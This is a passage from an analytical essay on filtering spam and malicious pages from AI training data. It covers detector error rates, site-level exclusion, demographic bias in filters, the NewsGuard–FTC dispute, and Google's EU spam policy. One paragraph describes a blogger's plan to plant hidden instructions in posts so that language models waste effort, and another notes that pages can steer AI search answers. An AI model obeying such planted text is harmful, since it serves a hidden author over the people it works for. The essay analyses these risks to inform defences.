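For half of the flagged pages to be malicious, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate page in 1,100. The best-balanced existing defence in the *PromptSleuth* test had a 65% detection rate and a 12% false-alarm rate. At those rates, it would remove about 120 million legitimate pages from this corpus while catching 650,000 malicious ones.

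A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If another detector with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate examined only the flagged pages, and its errors were independent, 89% of the pages flagged by both would be malicious. Together, the two detectors would miss 190,000 malicious pages, compared with 100,000 for the first alone. In practice their errors would overlap, since both might wrongly flag an article that quotes an attack.

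A developer would hardly miss 1% of its legitimate pages. The Olmo team kept only about one web document in eighty, and most of what it dropped wasn't malicious. The loss matters more to an owner whose whole site is excluded, and to people who ask a model about a subject that few other sites cover. Errors tend to cluster, so a detector that confuses quoted attacks with real ones might flag much of a security researcher's blog.

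### Pages or whole sites

Suppose outsiders have posted spam on five of a forum's 1,000 pages. Applied to each page separately, the same detector would remove four or five of the spammed pages and about ten good ones. Excluding the whole forum would remove all five spammed pages and all 995 good ones. On average, the site-level rule would remove an extra half a spammed page and about 985 more good pages.

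Many sites are open to this kind of spam, since Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. The harm from losing such sites is hard to measure. Blocking eight of them barely lowered an agent's grades in the Cornell experiment, but the grades may not have reflected the loss of first-hand experience.

Site-level exclusion makes more sense for the limescale shop. Its owner wrote everything on the site, including a false claim, which a page-level detector would probably miss, so his other pages deserve less trust too. Checking an address also takes very little compute. But to tell the shop from the forum, a developer has to work out who wrote the spam, and the blocklists in open pipelines don't record that.

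The rule for excluding a site also matters. A developer who excluded every site with at least one flagged page would almost certainly exclude even a spam-free forum of 1,000 pages. A better rule might be to exclude a site when the detector flags at least 10% of its pages. This would keep the spammed forum, which would have about 14 flagged pages in 1,000, but exclude a site made entirely of spam.

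The 10% rule wrongly excludes small sites more often than large ones, though. If errors are independent, an honest site with five pages has about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, because a single error is enough, while an honest site with 1,000 pages practically never exceeds it. Small sites are also less likely to be checked manually, as with the Falcon team's blocklist.

### Whose text the filters remove

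A 1% error rate would do less damage if the errors were spread evenly across the web. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested whether filters for toxic and low-quality text affect some groups of people more than others. They didn't test spam filters, but many spam filters also rely on word lists and classifiers.

The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They used software to find people's names in the documents and match them to a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, which records facts such as gender and birthplace. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. The researchers sorted these into four groups by gender and origin, counting ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial. They then ran seven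 filters and measured how much mentions of each group fell.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 corpus | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier: FastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier: profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
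| Toxicity classifier: Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Among people of the same origin, all five filters removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most. This is slightly too strong, since the hate-speech list removed a larger share of mentions of post-colonial men (0.6%) than of Western women (0.5%).

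The effect on the corpus is small. Applying the table's percentages to the number of mentions gives women 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list, the harshest of the five. The quality classifiers removed far more text and took more of it from men. The one trained on pages linked from Reddit raised women's share to 24.7%, so in a pipeline that used both kinds of filter, the quality classifier could more than offset the word list's effect.

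The kind of text removed may matter more than the totals. Among Western women whose mentions were removed by the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't in the group's top five before filtering. The filters therefore seem to have removed a lot of sexual content. A developer may well want that, and the researchers accept that it isn't necessarily harmful. But a word list can't distinguish pornography from a news report about a performer's lawsuit. The hate-speech list was even cruder. Its five most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which could catch histories of slavery and wedding announcements.

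The filters also differed in what they flagged. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so two developers who both say they filter toxic text could be removing quite different material.

The quality classifiers were also no substitute for the toxicity filters. The one trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the toxicity filters flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences made up a slightly larger share of what was left.

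The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, and the database contains more men than women and more Westerners than others. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered text, so the study can't show whether these losses would change a model's answers.

Earlier audits reached broadly similar conclusions. In 2021 Dodge and others examined C4, a corpus built from a 2019 crawl, and found that its filtering was associated with a loss of terms for vulnerable groups, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's summary. Stranisci and Hardmeier also cite work by Lucy and others on language filters, which can exclude people who write non-standard varieties of English.

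Spam filters could have similar biases, for example against honest small shops whose pages resemble adverts, or people who write awkwardly in a second language. Auditors could check by collecting honest sites of both kinds and counting how many each filter removes.

### Recognising text the model rarely saw

Removing bad text may also make a model worse at recognising it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 experiment by Shayne Longpre and others in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxic text. A model trained on little spam might likewise be easier to fool with a spam page during retrieval, though this is an extrapolation because the experiment concerned toxicity.

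Other results show that filtering can make models better overall. FineWeb-Edu kept less than a tenth of FineWeb's text, and a model trained on it did considerably better on school science questions. The two findings are compatible because a science test doesn't measure how well a model detects manipulation. A developer that judged its filters only by general test scores might not notice that the model had become easier to deceive.

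The loss may be modest in practice because filters miss so much. Even the stricter of the two quality classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested left 69% of the harmful sentences in place. Developers can also fine-tune a model or a separate detector to recognise spam later, using labelled examples, including spam they removed from the corpus. This wouldn't fully replace training on a wide range of text, though, because the fine-tuned detectors in *PIDS-Bench* raised too many false alarms on text from unfamiliar sources.

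### Rivals who spam and owners who opt out

If a spam flag can exclude a whole site from training data, a business has a reason to get a competitor's site flagged. The limescale shop's owner could fill a rival's customer forum with spam so that AI developers exclude the rival's site.

Marketers worry mostly about sabotage that damages a brand's reputation, rather than sabotage that gets its site excluded. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, Charlie Marchant, who runs the search marketing agency Exposure Ninja, says competitors could pay for forum posts, reviews and sponsored articles that make a brand look bad in AI answers. Jordan Parkes of the research company ZeroClick Labs thinks such attacks can ruin a reputation, but that competitors "can't really de-rank you in ChatGPT". Charlie Terry, who runs another marketing agency, doubts that even attacks on reputation work well against established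 brands, because models combine many sources. None of them describes a rival getting a site excluded, so that form of sabotage is a hypothetical risk rather than a documented practice.

The risk of sabotage is still a good argument against hasty site-level exclusion. If one flagged page is enough to exclude a site, a saboteur could get a thousand pages excluded with a single comment, whereas page-level filtering would exclude only the pages he managed to spam. Under the 10% rule, he would have to spam roughly another hundred pages of the forum, which its moderators would probably notice.

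A saboteur might also frame a competitor by promoting the competitor's site from a page that never appears in the answer. Promoting a site this way sometimes worked in the Bing experiments by Nestaas and colleagues.

The blocking of AI systems by site owners themselves is much better documented. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They measured the share of tokens from sites whose robots.txt completely blocked at least one crawler run by an AI developer or a web archive. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, that share rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

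These figures are more than two years old, and they count a site that blocks one company the same as a site that blocks all of them. Site owners treated the companies very differently. Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of tokens, compared with 4.1% for sites that blocked Meta.

Longpre and colleagues point out that if crawlers obey opt-out rules, the remaining text comes less from news sites and forums and more from organisations and online shops. Spammers have no reason to opt out, so as honest site owners withdraw, spam is likely to make up a larger share of the remaining text, even if spammers publish nothing new.

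Some site owners want to go further than robots.txt. Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, describes a plan to end every blog post with a hidden instruction that would make a language model waste time and money on a pointless task. Bailey considers robots.txt ineffective because crawler operators can choose to ignore it, but isn't sure the hidden instruction would work either. In a training corpus, the instruction would be ordinary text and would probably do very little. The blog could also lose some human readers who find it through search, because Google has a rule against hidden text. But if an AI developer responded by excluding the whole blog, Bailey would have achieved the original aim of keeping it out of training data.

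Site owners could, in theory, make their sites look like spam so that developers exclude them from training data. This is a poor plan because they would risk losing their place in search results, and robots.txt already gives them a safer way to opt out.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

A developer that doesn't want to judge sites itself can buy ratings from a company such as NewsGuard, whose journalists score news sites out of 100. Its customers include firms that advise advertisers and, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), AI companies looking for trustworthy information. A customer could exclude a low-scoring site or just give it less weight.

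The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, began investigating NewsGuard in May 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026), the FTC sent a 21-page demand for documents, and NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages. NewsGuard sued the agency in February 2026.

The FTC says its concern is competition. It and eight states accused the advertising agencies Dentsu, WPP Media and Publicis of agreeing on a common standard for avoiding certain websites, based partly on what NewsGuard and similar groups called misinformation. The FTC argued that the agencies would otherwise have competed to develop better and cheaper standards, and that the agreement deprived sites with disfavoured political views of income. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* reports that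 the agencies settled and accepted ten-year orders against coordinating such boycotts. Foretek (2026) reports in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* that the FTC also denied that its investigation of NewsGuard was retaliation.

NewsGuard (2026) argues in its complaint that the US Constitution doesn't allow the government to correct what it sees as bias in private speech, and that the FTC designed its demand to wear NewsGuard down. It also objects to the terms on which the FTC let two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG, merge. According to the complaint, the FTC held up the merger until the companies agreed not to use NewsGuard's ratings.

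Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, accuses NewsGuard, which scored it 20, of targeting conservative media. But the scores quoted in Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* don't divide neatly by politics. The conservative *National Review* scored 92.5 and CNN 80, while Fox News scored 69.5 and the left-leaning MS NOW 49.5. These few scores can't show whether the ratings are fair overall, but they give critics something specific to dispute, unlike a developer's unpublished blocklist.

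The FTC withdrew its demand on 17 April 2026, two days after announcing its action against the agencies (FTC, 2026), and argued that the settlement had resolved the matter. A judge then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, its lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The court has not yet ruled.

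The settlement covers advertising agencies, not AI developers, but developers that agreed to use the same blocklist of news sites could face a similar complaint. A developer that chose its own exclusions would probably be safer, because the FTC's case depends on an agreement between competitors.

Shared blocklists can also spread mistakes. Dolma 3's blocklist draws on those behind FineWeb and RefinedWeb, so a site wrongly included in one list could be missing from several corpora, even if their builders never agreed to exclude it.

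### Google and the European Commission

A European regulator challenged Google's spam policy on site reputation abuse, introduced in March 2024. The policy targets outside content placed on a well-ranked site to benefit from its standing. News publishers complained that it also punished sponsored sections and product reviews, which many of them rely on for income.

The European Commission opened an investigation into Google in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates large technology platforms. It was concerned that Google was demoting publishers for making money in a common and legitimate way, according to Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

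Google called the investigation misguided and maintains that the policy protects users from deceptive pages. But on 30 August 2026 it stopped applying manual demotions under the policy to searches in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, notes that the policy remains unchanged elsewhere, so a page's ranking can now depend on where the searcher is.

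The Commission welcomed the change and will monitor how Google applies it, according to Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy*. Neither step formally closes the case.

Both sides have a point, because the same arrangement can be honest or abusive. A newspaper's gardening section might include an accurate sponsored guide to limescale. The descaling shop's owner could also pay the newspaper to publish his false certification claim, and the newspaper's reputation would help the claim rank. Penalising only false or misleading sponsored articles would be fairer to publishers, but checking facts is much harder than establishing who supplied an article.

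### Notice, appeal and return

Publishers were able to complain to the Commission because they knew Google had penalised them. When Google takes a manual action against a site, it notifies the owner, who can appeal. An automated drop in ranking is less obvious, but the owner can still notice falling visitor numbers and check where the site ranks.

Site owners may never find out that a developer has excluded their site from a training corpus. Training doesn't send visitors to a site, so exclusion doesn't reduce its traffic. OpenAI excludes some domains but doesn't publish the list, and developers appear to offer no equivalent of Google's notice. An owner can check an open corpus such as Dolma 3, but this shows only what one research group did.

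A site also takes longer to return to a training corpus than to search results. Suppose the forum's moderators delete the last of the spam on 1 June 2026. If Google had issued a manual action against the forum, it could lift the penalty once it accepted an appeal. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended in about May, so if OpenAI had excluded the forum from that corpus, the clean-up would have come too late. A later model's corpus could include the forum, but only if OpenAI checked the domain again instead of reusing its old list.

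Search penalties usually do more immediate harm than exclusion from training data. A manual demotion can remove part of a publisher's income almost overnight, as Stanciuc explains, whereas many owners want AI developers to leave their sites out. A forum missing from a training corpus can also still appear in AI answers through retrieval. These lower stakes may justify a simpler appeals process than the one for search. But people who ask a model about the forum's subject may also get a worse answer, and they have even less chance than the owner of discovering why.

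Developers could fix some of this with little effort. They could let spam flags expire unless a new check confirmed them, and recheck excluded domains before finalising each corpus. They could also let verified owners ask whether their whole site is excluded. Spammers could ask too, but a yes or no wouldn't reveal the detection signs and thresholds that developers have good reason to keep secret.

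Reviewing every flagged page by hand would be unrealistic. At one minute each, the 10.89 million flagged pages in the opening example would take one person about 180,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work. Human reviewers would do more good checking site-level exclusions, because there are far fewer of them and each mistake does more damage.
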